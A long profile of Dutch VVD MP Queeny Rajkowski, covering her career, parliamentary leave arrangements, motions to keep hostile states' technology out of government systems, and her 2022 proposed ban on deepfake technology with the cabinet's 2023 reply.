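# Queeny Rajkowski, Dutch MP and former VVD spokesperson on digital affairs

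## From Utrecht's council to the House of Representatives

Queeny Rajkowski (born 1988) is a Dutch politician of the People's Party for Freedom and Democracy (VVD), a liberal-conservative party. She has sat in the House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer), the directly elected lower house of the Dutch parliament, since March 2021, with two interruptions for maternity leave. She was the VVD's spokesperson on digital affairs until the summer of 2024. In that role she pressed the cabinet to keep technology from hostile states out of government, proposed a ban on deepfakes (images, sound or video made or altered with AI that are hard to tell from the real thing) and spoke on rules for AI and algorithms. The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence, a few weeks after she took her seat, and the EU adopted it shortly before she handed on the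 digital affairs portfolio.

### Studies, work and the Utrecht council

Rajkowski grew up in Arnhem with a Polish father and a half-Polish mother. She moved to Utrecht to study economics, switched after a year to public administration at Leiden University, and joined the VVD in 2008. She was also active in the JOVD, an independent youth organisation tied to the VVD. In *Queeny Rajkowski*, her profile on the Dutch House of Representatives' website, she traces her work as an MP to what her parents told her about living without freedom, and adds that unrest in the world has made her more determined. This fits her record, since nearly every portfolio she has held has involved safety or security, although politicians write such statements with voters in mind.

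She started working for the municipality of Utrecht in 2013. She then worked in education at two companies, Orion Duurzaam Leren and eFocus. In 2016 she moved to Valtech, a digital agency, where she became head of learning and development, a job she gave up when she entered parliament. She came to digital policy with a background in training at a technology firm, not in engineering or technology law.

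Alongside this, Rajkowski sat on the Utrecht municipal council. She won her seat in 2014 as fifth on the VVD's list and became the group's spokesperson on safety. In 2018 the party put her second on its list. After that election she became deputy leader of the council group and also took on jobs and income. She left the council on 4 February 2021, about six weeks before the parliamentary election.

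The national newspaper *De Telegraaf* reported two of the positions she took on the council. In 2015 she criticised SPO, the body responsible for Utrecht's public primary schools, for dropping Zwarte Piet, the blackface companion of Sinterklaas, from its celebrations. She said SPO had not properly consulted parents. She also wanted the city to close its street prostitution zone and allow window prostitution instead. Nothing in her council work clearly foreshadowed her later role in The Hague as spokesperson on digital affairs.

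### Three elections

Rajkowski has won a seat in the House three times. These are the figures from the official returns of the Electoral Council, the body that establishes the results of Dutch national elections:

| Election | Place on the VVD list | Preference votes | VVD seats (of 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 13 | 3,246 | 34 |
| November 2023 | 12 | 3,289 | 24 |
| October 2025 | 12 | 5,565 | 22 |

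Dutch voters choose one candidate on a party's list, and the vote counts first for the party. A candidate who personally wins roughly 17,500 votes, a quarter of the number needed for a seat in these elections, can enter ahead of higher-placed candidates. Everyone else enters in list order. Rajkowski never came near that threshold, so she owes each of her seats to the list position the party gave her. Her personal vote hardly changed during the years she worked on digital affairs. It rose by about two thirds in 2025, after a year on asylum and migration, while the VVD lost two seats. The increase is weak evidence, since a few thousand votes can come from one well-timed television appearance, but there is no sign in the results that digital policy won her a following among voters.

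She took her seat on 31 March 2021, the first member of the House of Polish descent.

### What a spokesperson can do with a motion

A parliamentary group divides subjects among its MPs, each of whom speaks for the party on their subjects in debates and committees. On technical matters, the rest of the group usually votes as the spokesperson advises. Rajkowski's first portfolio covered digitisation, government IT, telecommunications, cybersecurity and the General Intelligence and Security Service (AIVD), the civilian intelligence service.

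Her most visible tool was the motion, a short text asking the cabinet to do something, which the House puts to a vote. An adopted motion carries political weight but is not legally binding. Before the vote, the minister can advise against the motion or leave it to the judgement of the House (*oordeel Kamer*), which signals no objection to its adoption. MPs welcome the second response, but it often means the minister was already willing to do what the motion asks. MPs cannot table motions in an ordinary committee debate. They have to request a "two-minute debate" in the full House afterwards, where each speaker has two minutes, mostly used to read motions aloud.

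The texts follow a fixed pattern, as an example from later in her career shows. *Motie van het lid Rajkowski* (Rajkowski, 2025) opens with the formula that the House has heard the deliberation. It then gives a consideration, that academic freedom needs a safe climate for teaching and research, and a finding, that vandalism, intimidation and threats of violence at educational institutions create unsafe situations that restrict that freedom. The operative part follows, requesting that the government enter into consultations.

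The House adopted it. Four months later Rajkowski and Boomsma (2026) cited it in *Motie van de leden Rajkowski en Boomsma* as one of several motions on safety in higher education that the House had already passed. They wrote that physical, digital and social safety were still under pressure, and gave the growing insecurity of Jewish students and staff as an example. This time they asked for a baseline measurement of safety policy in the sector. It would have been better to have that baseline before the earlier motions, because without it nobody can tell whether they helped. This sequence is fairly typical. A motion can oblige a minister to respond, and a minister who ignores one will have to explain why, but an MP who wants a result has to keep coming back with questions or another motion. The House's last resort is a vote of no confidence, which hardly anyone would call over government software.

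Rajkowski benefited from belonging to a governing party. Mark Rutte of the VVD was prime minister throughout her years on digital affairs, so she addressed her motions to cabinets that included her own party. Coalition MPs can often sound out a minister before tabling anything, but they also have reason to avoid motions that would embarrass their own ministers.

### The Committee for Digital Affairs

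Much of the work took place in the Committee for Digital Affairs, the standing House committee that deals with digital policy and questions ministers on it. Both the committee and Rajkowski were new to the House. Before 2021, digital subjects went to the committee that followed the ministry in charge, so government IT tended to go to the Interior committee, telecoms to Economic Affairs and cybercrime to Justice. In 2020, a temporary committee of MPs on the digital future concluded that parliament had too weak a grip on digitisation and recommended a standing committee. The House created one after the 2021 election.

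In the farewell speeches that the Tweede Kamer (2023) published that December, the Speaker still described the committee as new when thanking one of its departing members, Lisa van Ginneken of the liberal party D66.

Rajkowski also joined the committees for the Interior, for Economic Affairs and Climate Policy, and for Justice and Security. This was a heavy load but a sensible one, because the new committee had not taken over everything, and the ministers who controlled the budgets and wrote the laws still answered to the older committees. Her AIVD work in particular belonged with the Interior committee, since the Minister of the Interior is responsible for the service.

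### The first leave, and why she seems to vanish in 2023

Rajkowski won re-election in November 2023, took her seat in early December and began maternity leave on 8 December. Jacqueline van den Hil, also of the VVD, held the seat until Rajkowski returned on 29 March 2024.

The misunderstanding comes from how Dutch law arranges such leave. An MP has no employer who could hire a temp, and nobody else may cast her vote, so since 2006 the law has allowed temporary dismissal. At the MP's request, the Speaker releases her from the seat for sixteen weeks. The next available candidate on the party's list becomes a full member of the House for that time, with the right to speak, vote and table motions. After sixteen weeks, the substitute's membership ends and the original member's resumes automatically, without a new appointment. In the meantime she is, strictly speaking, not an MP. Lists of Rajkowski's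 terms of office therefore show an end date of 7 December 2023 and a new start on 29 March 2024, exactly sixteen weeks after the leave began.

Good Friday fell on 29 March that year, so her first sitting day came after Easter. On 2 April, the Speaker welcomed Rajkowski and two other MPs, Ilana Rooderkerk and Hanneke van der Werf, back from maternity leave, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Mededelingen* (2024), the announcements from that day's sitting. Members drummed on their benches, and the Speaker read out a poem about a pregnant woman.

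Critics of the fixed term have used Rajkowski's case as an example. A response on Internetconsultatie.nl, the government site where the public can comment on draft laws, cites a headline in the newspaper *AD* about an unwanted six months of maternity leave and mentions the same three newly elected MPs. Her formal leave lasted sixteen weeks, so the six months presumably include time before the new House met. The writer argues more broadly that the 2006 law has not solved every problem and that politics has fallen behind the rest of working life. The explanatory memorandum to a bill on leave for elected representatives, published online by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the Dutch senate, makes the same case. It lists the kinds of leave that employees have by law, including leave for adoption, foster care and short emergencies, and states that representatives lack such arrangements and sometimes face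 an impossible choice between family and office.

### From digital affairs to asylum

When Rajkowski returned in the spring of 2024, she took up digitisation, cybersecurity and the AIVD again. The VVD group had shrunk by ten seats, and her portfolio now also included childcare. She held this portfolio for about three months, until the cabinet of Dick Schoof took office in July 2024 and the party moved her to asylum, migration, the AIVD and racism. Her colleague Martijn Buijsse spoke for the VVD in the debate on the digital budget that autumn.

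Politically, the move was hardly a demotion, since asylum, unlike digital affairs, was among the most contested subjects in the country. But it interrupted her work on AI just as the AI Act was entering into force and the Netherlands had to start applying it. She kept the AIVD portfolio, which still connected her to the issue of hostile states' activities in the Netherlands, digital or otherwise.

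Her committees changed accordingly. By 2025, an earlier version of her parliamentary profile, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Queeny Rajkowski*, listed Asylum and Migration; Education, Culture and Science; the Interior; and Justice and Security, but no longer Digital Affairs. The motions on universities date from this period, as does one from the debate on the asylum budget. In that motion, *Motie van het lid Rajkowski*, Rajkowski (2026) said refugees with residence permits had assaulted, threatened and intimidated other residents at Stek Oost, a housing complex in Amsterdam. She asked the minister to work out a common framework of safety and management agreements with the association of Dutch municipalities. The subject is closer to her work as safety spokesperson in Utrecht than to digital affairs.

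### The second leave and her return

Less than two months after that motion, Rajkowski went on leave for another sixteen weeks. The Speaker's announcement in the Tweede Kamer's *Mededelingen* gives the dates of her temporary leave as 31 March up to and including 20 July 2026. Ruud Verkuijlen of the VVD took the seat. The Tweede Kamer's *Beëdiging van de heer Verkuijlen*, the verbatim record of his swearing-in, shows that the credentials committee found his appointment in order and that he became a member after making the required declarations and promises.

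Verkuijlen had first entered the House in 2025, according to Tweede Kamer records, when he filled the vacancy left by Van den Hil. Van den Hil had replaced Rajkowski during her first leave, then later returned to parliament and resigned. The VVD needed another substitute that spring when one of its MPs fell ill. The Tweede Kamer's *Beëdiging van mevrouw Van Groningen* records that Dieke van Groningen filled in from 12 May to 31 August. This leave also lasted sixteen weeks, because the law sets the same length for illness and maternity leave.

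Rajkowski has resumed her seat, since an MP on temporary dismissal cannot table motions and she tabled at least two on 9 November 2026, both on digital subjects. Rajkowski and Ceder (2026) proposed a pilot with a "Dutch Tech Force" in *Motie van het lid Rajkowski c.s. over een pilot*. Rajkowski and Beckerman (2026) called for an investigation into how the police could notify victims of cybercrime more often in *Motie van het lid Rajkowski c.s. over onderzoek naar mogelijkheden*. Both motions belong to the file on the 2027 budget of the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate. They very probably come from the Committee for Digital Affairs' debate on the digital parts of the budget, which the Tweede Kamer had scheduled for the same day.

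It is less certain whether the VVD has formally given her the digital portfolio back. Any MP may table a motion on any subject, and colleagues stand in for one another. But she tabled two motions on one day, in what was very likely the committee's main budget debate of the year, and that looks more like the work of a spokesperson than of a substitute.

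## Keeping technology from hostile states out of government

On cybersecurity, Rajkowski mainly tried to get technology from states with offensive cyber programmes out of government systems and vital infrastructure. An offensive cyber programme is a state's organised effort to spy on, influence or sabotage other countries by digital means. In Dutch debates the term usually refers to Russia and China, though MPs tend not to name them in the texts they put to a vote. Rajkowski began with a smaller proposal about testing the systems government already had.

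### A test borrowed from the central bank

De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, has a programme called TIBER-NL, in which testers attack a financial institution as a real opponent would. The institution learns which parts of its systems withstand the attack, repairs the rest and shares the experience with others. On 28 October 2021, Rajkowski, Ceder and colleagues (2021) asked the government in *Motie van het lid Rajkowski c.s* to find out whether these tests, or similar ones, could also work inside central government, and to report by 1 April 2022. Ten MPs from other parties signed with her, which is less impressive than it sounds because the motion only asked ministers to investigate and no supplier stood to lose a contract.

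Central government did get such a test, called TIBER-Rijk. In the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2024), the record of a committee debate that September, the state secretary for digitalisation describes it as the central bank's method adapted for central government. Rajkowski had asked officials to consider this, though they might have copied the bank even without the House's motion.

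### The two motions of 2022

The next request was harder to meet. On 29 March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Rajkowski and Van Weerdenburg, an MP for Geert Wilders's radical-right PVV, asked for a scan of the vital sector (*Motie van de leden Rajkowski en Van Weerdenburg*, 2022). This sector covers services whose failure would disrupt society, such as electricity, drinking water and payments. The scan was to identify equipment and software from countries with an offensive cyber agenda against the Netherlands, particularly in core systems. The state secretary, Alexandra van Huffelen, had already promised the VVD an investigation into keeping such products out of central government tenders, and the scan was to feed into it.

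Three months later, on 30 June, Rajkowski, Van Weerdenburg and colleagues (2022) addressed tenders in *Motie van het lid Rajkowski c.s*. They stated that government could not keep these countries out of certain tenders, and blamed outdated purchasing guidelines, the lack of a central policy and poor information-sharing. They asked for a guideline for central government and its suppliers that would allow products and services from such countries to be excluded from certain tenders, and for the cabinet to report before the Christmas recess. The seven signatories ranged from the Socialist Party and the Party for the Animals to the PVV. The House adopted both motions.

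The MPs asked for a way to exclude products from some tenders, not for a ban on Russian or Chinese technology. Neither text names a country.

### The cabinet's reply of April 2023

Van Huffelen answered on 17 April 2023, nearly four months late. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Beslisnota Kamerbrief aanpassingen moties Rajkowski* (2023), an internal note published with the reply, describes a meeting on 31 March. Interior ministry officials there were still asking for the letter to explain what the cabinet had stepped up since the motions, when results would arrive, how far the scan should reach and how a buyer could keep a supplier out. These were the House's main questions. The officials also mentioned press reports about Chinese Hikvision cameras in some Dutch trains, which had drawn MPs' attention back to the subject.

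The final letter, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2023), starts from what the cabinet called a country-neutral policy. A government buyer does not rule out suppliers from particular countries in advance, but assesses the risk of each purchase. Van Huffelen listed the questions a buyer should consider:

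1. Does the supplier come from a country whose laws oblige companies to cooperate with the state, especially its intelligence or military services, or is it under the control of a party from such a country? Is it a state-owned company?
2. Does that country run an active offensive intelligence programme against Dutch interests, or are relations so tense that hostile acts are conceivable?
3. Would the supplier get extensive access to sensitive places, sensitive IT systems or vital infrastructure, where misuse could threaten national security?
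4. Are there workable measures that would bring the risk under control?

Exclusion is an option only if the first three considerations all apply, the available measures fall short and the law permits it. The cabinet had already used this reasoning for antivirus software, mobile telecoms networks and C2000, the emergency services' communication system.

"Country-neutral" is a slightly odd name for this policy, because two of the four questions are about the country, and a Chinese manufacturer would probably raise concerns on both before anyone had looked at its product. But under the policy, origin alone can't decide the outcome. A Chinese desk lamp passes because it has no access to anything, while a Chinese router in a ministry's network might not.

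Since 2018 and 2019 the government had offered buyers a quick scan for spotting risks, a manual for a fuller analysis and legal guidance on dealing with the risks they found. On enforcement, Van Huffelen used the letter to make these tools compulsory for relevant purchases within central government, but they were optional for local authorities and vital companies. She also pointed to an online set of cybersecurity requirements for purchases, and announced security requirements for suppliers on contracts that affect national security, the *Algemene Beveiligingseisen voor Rijksoverheidsopdrachten* (ABRO). She considered this package the guideline the House had requested.

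### What procurement law allows

On paper, a ministry could often turn away a Chinese bidder. The general procurement act of 2012 allows government buyers to exclude suppliers from countries outside the Government Procurement Agreement, a World Trade Organization treaty that neither China nor Russia had joined. Buyers must treat suppliers from countries covered by the treaty no less favourably than EU companies. For defence and security contracts, a separate act allows buyers to exclude suppliers from anywhere outside the EU.

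But these rules apply to the bidder, who may not be the manufacturer. If a Dutch installer offers a camera system with Chinese cameras, the ministry is dealing with a Dutch supplier. The same goes for a European server that contains a Chinese component, or for software that a subcontractor in a third country delivers. To keep such products out, the buyer has to set requirements for the product itself, such as how it handles data or who can access it remotely. Under European procurement law, these requirements must be relevant to the contract and proportionate, so the buyer has to justify them each time, which makes it hard to write a single rule for all tenders. Van Huffelen conceded that the existing options could not remove every risk, and said the economics minister was looking into what extra measures the rules needed.

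The cabinet also objected in principle. In September 2024, a later state secretary, Zsolt Szabó, argued to the Committee for Digital Affairs that excluding technology by country would miss its purpose because all technology carries risk, whoever supplies it. An example from the same debate supports him, since it involved a vulnerability that removing Chinese hardware would not have fixed. In February 2024, Dutch military intelligence had disclosed Chinese espionage malware on a separate computer network of the armed forces. Jesse Six Dijkstra of the centrist party NSC pointed out that the vulnerable equipment had not come from China, and he believed it was American.

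It is a good argument against relying on origin alone, but a weaker one for giving origin less weight. A manufacturer can fix a flaw in its product but can do much less about a law that obliges it to help its government's intelligence services, which is why Van Huffelen's own list started with such laws.

### How far the reply met the motions

On the guideline, the cabinet came fairly close to what the motion asked. The MPs had wanted a way to keep products out of certain tenders, and the compulsory tools provide one. Szabó later told the committee that, contrary to the motion, the cabinet did not categorically exclude parties in advance. He misread the motion, which had never asked for categorical exclusion. His reading also let the cabinet present the disagreement as one of principle, when the real question was how well the new rules worked.

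Buyers must use the tools, but a buyer who finds a risk and accepts it has still followed the procedure. Van Huffelen gave no figures on how often anyone had turned a supplier away. Outside central government, little was compulsory. In the 2024 debate, the PVV's spokesperson passed on a complaint from the association of Dutch municipalities that there were plenty of guides and sets of requirements, but no single policy and nobody in charge.

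Van Huffelen handed the scan to the Minister of Justice and Security, who is responsible for vital infrastructure, and promised the House an update in the second quarter of 2023.

### 2024: a new cabinet and the same policy

Other MPs, including Six Dijkstra, took up the subject. In April 2024, he tried and failed to get the outgoing cabinet to abandon country-neutral purchasing because of Chinese routers and switches in government. In the follow-up debate on 11 June, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Online veiligheid en cybersecurity*, he held back a motion on the issue because he wanted to see what the next cabinet would propose. In its accord, the new coalition had instructed that cabinet to reduce dependence on countries with an offensive cyber programme.

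Rajkowski spoke for less than a minute in that debate, shortly before she gave up the digital affairs portfolio. She tabled nothing because the cabinet had made what she called a clear commitment to support small and medium-sized firms against cybercrime. She recalled that the earlier debate had covered Chinese inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, and said consumers must be able to count on buying safe products.

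Her successor, Martijn Buijsse, raised the issue again on 12 September 2024, in his first committee debate. He welcomed the changes to tender procedures but told Szabó that the VVD did not consider the two motions fully carried out, because the House had still not seen a scan. He said MPs currently knew nothing at all about the equipment, software and cryptography in vital processes, and asked whether they could see an overview, in confidence if necessary.

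Szabó replied that no such overview existed and that each vital provider had to know what it used and what the risks were. He said the scan was very complex and that TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research, had been working on a study since 2023. Its first findings had just come in, and the justice minister would inform the House in early 2025. Szabó held his post for the PVV, which had co-signed both motions, but he defended the previous cabinet's policy almost unchanged. That suggests the policy reflected the ministries' views at least as much as any party's preference.

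### The end of the scan

The answer came on 8 December 2025, more than three and a half years after the motion. In the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Brief van de Minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2025), the minister, Foort van Oosten, wrote that a full scan of vital government and private sectors was neither feasible nor desirable. He referred to an earlier letter about a list of all central government IT, which had cited legal and practical limits as well as security risks. A central list of where the suspect equipment sits would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service, but this was equally true in March 2022, and the minister's office could have told the House then.

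Vital companies instead got a tool to check themselves. According to the NCTV's *Kamerbrief* (2025), a note by officials of the national coordinator for counterterrorism and security, TNO had explored how far vital providers depended on suppliers from risk countries and then developed the self-scan. Van Oosten described it as covering operational technology, the systems that run physical processes such as pumps and switches. In September 2024, the committee had decided that it wanted a technical briefing after the letter. Fourteen months later, officials noted that this confidential briefing still had to be planned.

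Van Oosten also announced that two new laws, the *Cyberbeveiligingswet* (on cybersecurity) and the *Wet weerbaarheid kritieke entiteiten* (on the resilience of critical organisations), would let the government order an organisation, as a last resort, to keep out products or services from specific suppliers when national security was at stake. The order could cover suppliers that intend to do harm or have close ties to a party that does. A supplier's home country and its laws on cooperation with the state can count as evidence of such ties. The first question on the 2023 list covered the same point, but under the new laws it can help justify a binding order, including one to a private company.

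He concluded that the cabinet had carried out the motion. That overstates what it did, since he had just declined to do what Rajkowski and Van Weerdenburg asked for. The House asked for one picture of the whole vital sector, but the cabinet made each organisation responsible for its own part. The *Cyberbeveiligingsbesluit* (2026), a decree of 8 July 2026 published in the Staatsblad, takes the same approach. It requires organisations under the cybersecurity law to check their direct suppliers and to keep a complete, current inventory of their assets. Much of the information for a scan would then exist, but it would be spread over many organisations.

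MPs have yet to debate Van Oosten's letter in committee. The vaste commissie voor Digitale Zaken's *Online veiligheid en cybersecurity* (2026) lists it on the agenda for 10 December 2026.

### ABRO in 2026

Van Huffelen had expected to start applying the supplier requirements at the end of 2024, but the cabinet did not approve them until 21 November 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. In *Tweede voortgangsrapportage ABRO-programma*, Rijkaart and Brekelmans (2025), the ministers of the Interior and of Defence, described a single set of requirements for all central government and police contracts that carry national security risks, with four levels running from departmental confidential to top secret. A company accepts the requirements in its contract. The Nationaal Bureau Industrieveiligheid, a joint office of the civilian and military intelligence services, checks whether the company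 complies, and the buyer can end the contract if it no longer does.

ABRO grew out of the defence ministry's rules for its own contractors, including rules on staff screening, digital security and changes in ownership. These rules address part of what the procurement acts miss, because they still apply after the buyer has chosen a supplier. A company that comes under foreign ownership during a contract has to deal with them again.

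Ministries, their agencies and the police are phasing in ABRO over two years, partly because the inspection office needs time to grow. The ministers planned an interim evaluation for the end of 2026. Local authorities, independent public bodies and vital companies may follow, but that requires a separate cabinet decision. ABRO does not apply to purchases that pose no national security risk.

Rajkowski can claim only part of the credit. Van Huffelen wrote that the cabinet had stepped up its work partly because of the motions. But according to a government letter of August 2024 in the records of the Tweede Kamer, the plan for supplier requirements came from the coalition agreement of the cabinet that took office in January 2022, before either motion. The motions did not start the programme, but they probably gave it political backing and gave ministers a reason to keep reporting on it.

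### Fallback options and Russian hackers

Rajkowski also wanted government to be prepared for system failures. Rajkowski (2023), a motion on cloud policy, asked the cabinet to make sure central government could carry on its main tasks to some extent during an internet outage. That summer, Rajkowski and Van Raan (2023) asked the cabinet to map how far vital sectors need fallback options, including analogue ones, because the legal rules for crisis plans did not mention such options and regulators therefore did not check for them. The House adopted the motion on its last day before the summer recess, the trade magazine Computable reported. In December 2025 Van Oosten declared this motion settled too, on the ground that the new laws require organisations to consider fallback options in their own risk assessments, although the House had again asked for an overview from the cabinet.

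In April 2022 Rajkowski called for the EU to add Russian cybercriminals to its sanctions list, so that they could no longer reach money they kept in Europe. The Curaçao Chronicle's *Dutch ruling party wants to add Russian hackers to EU sanctions list* (2022) quotes her as calling them "ordinary criminals" who attack Dutch businesses for money. The idea makes sense where prosecution is impossible because Russia does not hand over suspects. However, it only hurts hackers whom investigators can identify and who have assets within the EU's reach. The justice minister promised to raise her proposal with the foreign minister, according to the Tweede Kamer's records of a committee debate that spring.

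She later proposed the idea in motions. On 2 March 2026, speaking for the VVD in the committee's debate on the digital budget, she asked the cabinet what had become of those motions, according to the Tweede Kamer. Hackers had just stolen the data of more than six million customers of the telecoms company Odido. She also called for the quick introduction of NIS2, the European cybersecurity directive behind the *Cyberbeveiligingswet*, and said the Netherlands was already hopelessly behind on it.

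## The proposed ban on deepfake technology

In November 2022 Rajkowski asked the cabinet to ban deepfake technology, a stronger measure than any she had sought for Chinese or Russian equipment. She acknowledged that the VVD was generally optimistic about technology, but said it viewed deepfakes differently because of the harm they could do to people and countries.

### Sexual images and political deception

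The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een wetgevingsoverleg* (2022) records Rajkowski's speech of 14 November in a committee debate on the digital budget. She began with harmless deepfakes of the minister Hugo de Jonge dancing to hip-hop and Mark Rutte singing a Christmas song. She also acknowledged that film and game studios make good use of the technology, for instance to change a scene without calling the actor back.

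She then turned to sexual deepfakes. The documentary *Welmoed en de sexfakes*, broadcast the week before, had shown what happens to women when someone puts their face on another body in a pornographic video. Victims feel ashamed, she said, and some feel they have been assaulted. She also worried that deepfakes could sway an election, or start or worsen a war, but she gave no example of either.

She also said that 96% of deepfake videos online were revenge porn. The figure appears in research for the WODC, the justice ministry's research institute, on whether Dutch law protects people well enough against deepfakes. The researchers took it from a consultancy that searched the internet with detection software and classed 96% of the deepfakes it found as pornographic and non-consensual. Rajkowski added the word "revenge", which is doubtful because she also said the victims are often famous women,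 whom most makers have presumably never met. The figure also doesn't measure what share of the technology's users make pornography with it, which matters a good deal for a proposal to ban it.

Rajkowski had first asked for legislation a year earlier, and the cabinet had told her to wait for this research. The research was ready in January 2022, but ministers still hadn't responded by November. In the meantime, she had started her own bill with her VVD colleague Ulysse Ellian. She dropped it because the subject was so complicated and touched so many codes of law that she wanted more experts than the House could offer.

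### Two versions of the motion

Rajkowski and colleagues tabled a cautious motion, no. 59, during the debate, and the cabinet advised them to hold it. In its written advice on that day's motions, *Appreciatie moties ingediend tijdens het Wetgevingsoverleg* (2022), the cabinet said it would respond to the research before the Christmas recess and wanted to debate the options then. It considered a study of new offences for political disinformation unnecessary.

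Two weeks later, Rajkowski, Ellian and colleagues (2022) replaced the text with a much stronger version, *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Rajkowski* (no. 118), submitted by the same seven MPs from six parties.

| | No. 59, 14 November | No. 118, 29 November |
|---|---|---|
| Main request | Look in 2023 at how certain forms of deepfake technology could be countered | Introduce a bill in 2023 to counter certain forms of deepfake technology |
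| Ban | None | At least on making, offering, spreading, downloading or using deepfake technology, or technology that can be used to generate deepfakes |
| Political deception | Consider how "this bill" could criminalise influencing elections or political decisions through disinformation | The same, but only for disinformation by means of deepfakes and AI |

The first version (no. 59) referred to a bill that was not part of its request, so it needed correcting. The second version is also more careful about political deception, because the first would have had the cabinet consider criminalising all political disinformation.

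The ban comes almost word for word from the WODC research, which listed twelve options for regulation. The tenth was to examine how desirable it would be to prohibit making, offering, downloading or using deepfake technology. Rajkowski added "spreading" and turned a question for study into an instruction. She also left out the researchers' suggestion to confine the ban to the consumer market, which they based on the view that private citizens make nearly all non-consensual deepfake pornography.

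The House adopted the motion on 29 November. The official record, *Stemmingen moties Begrotingsonderdelen die zien op digitalisering*, lists every group in favour except the PVV and the Party for the Animals, which together held 23 of the 150 seats. The Socialist Party, the Christian parties and the far-right Forum for Democracy all voted for it, though few of the groups in favour can have wanted the motion carried out to the letter.

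### What the ban would have covered

The last part of the ban is the problem, because it covers technology that *can be used* to generate deepfakes. That includes general image generators, which can produce a fake photograph of a politician as well as a landscape or a logo. It also includes software that clones a voice for dubbing, and arguably any good video editor. The ban would have made Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download for free from August 2022, illegal to offer, download or use, whatever the user made with it.

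Rajkowski didn't intend that. She had told the committee that she wanted to ban part of deepfake technology and keep the restrictions "as targeted as possible", and in the press she raised the idea of an exception for legitimate business use. The motion has no such exception. Its reference to "certain forms" of the technology gave the cabinet some leeway, but the list that follows removes most of it by setting a minimum for the bill.

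An exception for business would also have left out many people with innocent purposes, including whoever made Hugo de Jonge dance.

### The cabinet's answer of June 2023

The government answered on 16 June 2023, about six months late. Franc Weerwind, the minister for legal protection, and Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, the justice minister and a member of Rajkowski's party, signed the response. In the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (2023), they shared the concern about victims but declined to draft the bill.

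They relied first on the researchers' conclusion that existing law could deal with most harmful deepfakes. At the time, Article 139h of the Criminal Code made it an offence to publish sexual images of someone without consent, including deepfakes. Privacy law bars most deepfakes of real people from being used outside the home unless the maker has a legal basis, such as consent. Victims can also go to a civil court.

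The researchers had found one gap. In their reading, article 139h did not cover someone who makes a sexual deepfake and keeps it to himself, because parliament had written that part of the article to address secret filming. The ministers disagreed, citing the article's explanatory notes, which cover images made by any means, and a conviction by the district court in The Hague in March 2021. For the same reason, they saw no need to copy the US state of Virginia, whose law explicitly covers such images regardless of how they were made. The ministers may well have been right about the article, but a single district court judgment is weak support, and adding a clarifying sentence to the code would have been a far smaller step than the ban.

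The research also found, less comfortably for the ministers, that enforcement is laborious and comes only after the harm is done, while the tools are freely available and copies spread easily. The ministers recognised this. They listed what victims could already use, including a voluntary code under which internet companies take down illegal material. The code set a 24-hour deadline only for child sexual abuse material. The ministers also promised an easily accessible place to report plainly unlawful content, expected in early 2024.

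The ministers held that article 127 was enough for elections. It punishes deception that invalidates a vote or diverts it to a candidate the voter did not intend. They gave the example of a deepfake with false voting instructions. But the more obvious danger is a fake video, released two days before the election, of a party leader saying something disgraceful. Article 127 hardly seems to cover this, because voters who believe the video still cast valid votes for the candidate they have chosen. The ministers referred to defamation and civil law for misleading material about candidates, but these work slowly compared with a campaign.

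They then applied the legal test for such a ban, which must serve a pressing public interest, be suited to that purpose and go no further than necessary. They doubted that the ban was suitable, because anyone could get around it by downloading software from a foreign provider that Dutch authorities could not easily identify or reach. They thought it went too far because it would also affect satire, teaching and medical research (researchers use synthetic brain scans to train software that detects tumours), and could conflict with freedom of expression and of the arts and sciences. They were not persuaded by limiting the ban to consumers either, because nobody had shown that consumers in general were responsible for the pornography.

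They backed the labelling duty in the draft AI Act instead of a ban. It would require people to disclose that AI had generated or altered an image, for instance with a watermark. The VVD had asked for watermarks before, and Rajkowski raised them again in a motion the following month.

### Which side had the better case

The ministers were right about the text of motion 118. A law that covers every tool capable of producing a deepfake would punish many people who have harmed no one, and any court would have found it hard to reconcile that with free expression.

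The ministers had a weaker case against regulating the tools at all. Criminal law deals with makers one at a time, after the image is out and the victim can't get it back. A rule for providers applies earlier and to far fewer parties. Determined users will find the software anyway, but many others won't try as hard. A teenager who would make a fake nude of a classmate with an app found in a minute may not bother if finding it takes an evening. Nobody has measured how large this effect would be, so the argument is only plausible. Before the ministers claimed in June that the law sufficed, Rajkowski had told the committee that legislation was not ready for the digital age.

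Labelling helps against only one of the two harms she named. A label can stop a voter from believing a fake speech, but it does little for a woman in a fake nude picture, because the humiliation doesn't depend on viewers believing the picture is real. In Welingelichte Kringen's *Meldingen van AI-naaktbeelden vertienvoudigd* (2026), Robbert Hoving, director of Offlimits, the Dutch centre of expertise on online abuse, describes victims who can't sleep, are afraid to go to school or think of suicide, and says it makes no difference whether the images are real.

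### From deepfake technology to nudify apps

The Senate had taken up the idea while the cabinet was still working on its answer. In *Motie van het lid Verkerk c.s*, dated 21 March 2023, Verkerk, Van Dijk and colleagues (2023) said that a ban on citizens using or accessing deepfake technology was defensible, and asked the government to study whether it would be lawful, workable and enforceable. Their motion was closer than motion 118 to what the WODC researchers had proposed, and it put the questions in a more sensible order.

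After the refusal, MPs gradually narrowed their target. In April 2025, *Motie van de leden Dral en Michon-Derkzen* (Dral and Michon-Derkzen, 2025) called for faster enforcement against deepfake websites and an adequate legal basis for it. Ingrid Michon-Derkzen, a VVD colleague of Rajkowski's, also signed the motion that came closest to reviving the ban, *Motie van het lid Van der Werf c.s.* (Van der Werf, Synhaeve and colleagues, 2026). That motion, dated 29 January 2026, asked the government to investigate whether and how it could ban "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photo into a realistic fake nude, and similar AI applications that make sexually explicit deepfakes of real people without consent. It targets harmful products, so it doesn't cover a general image generator merely because someone could misuse it.

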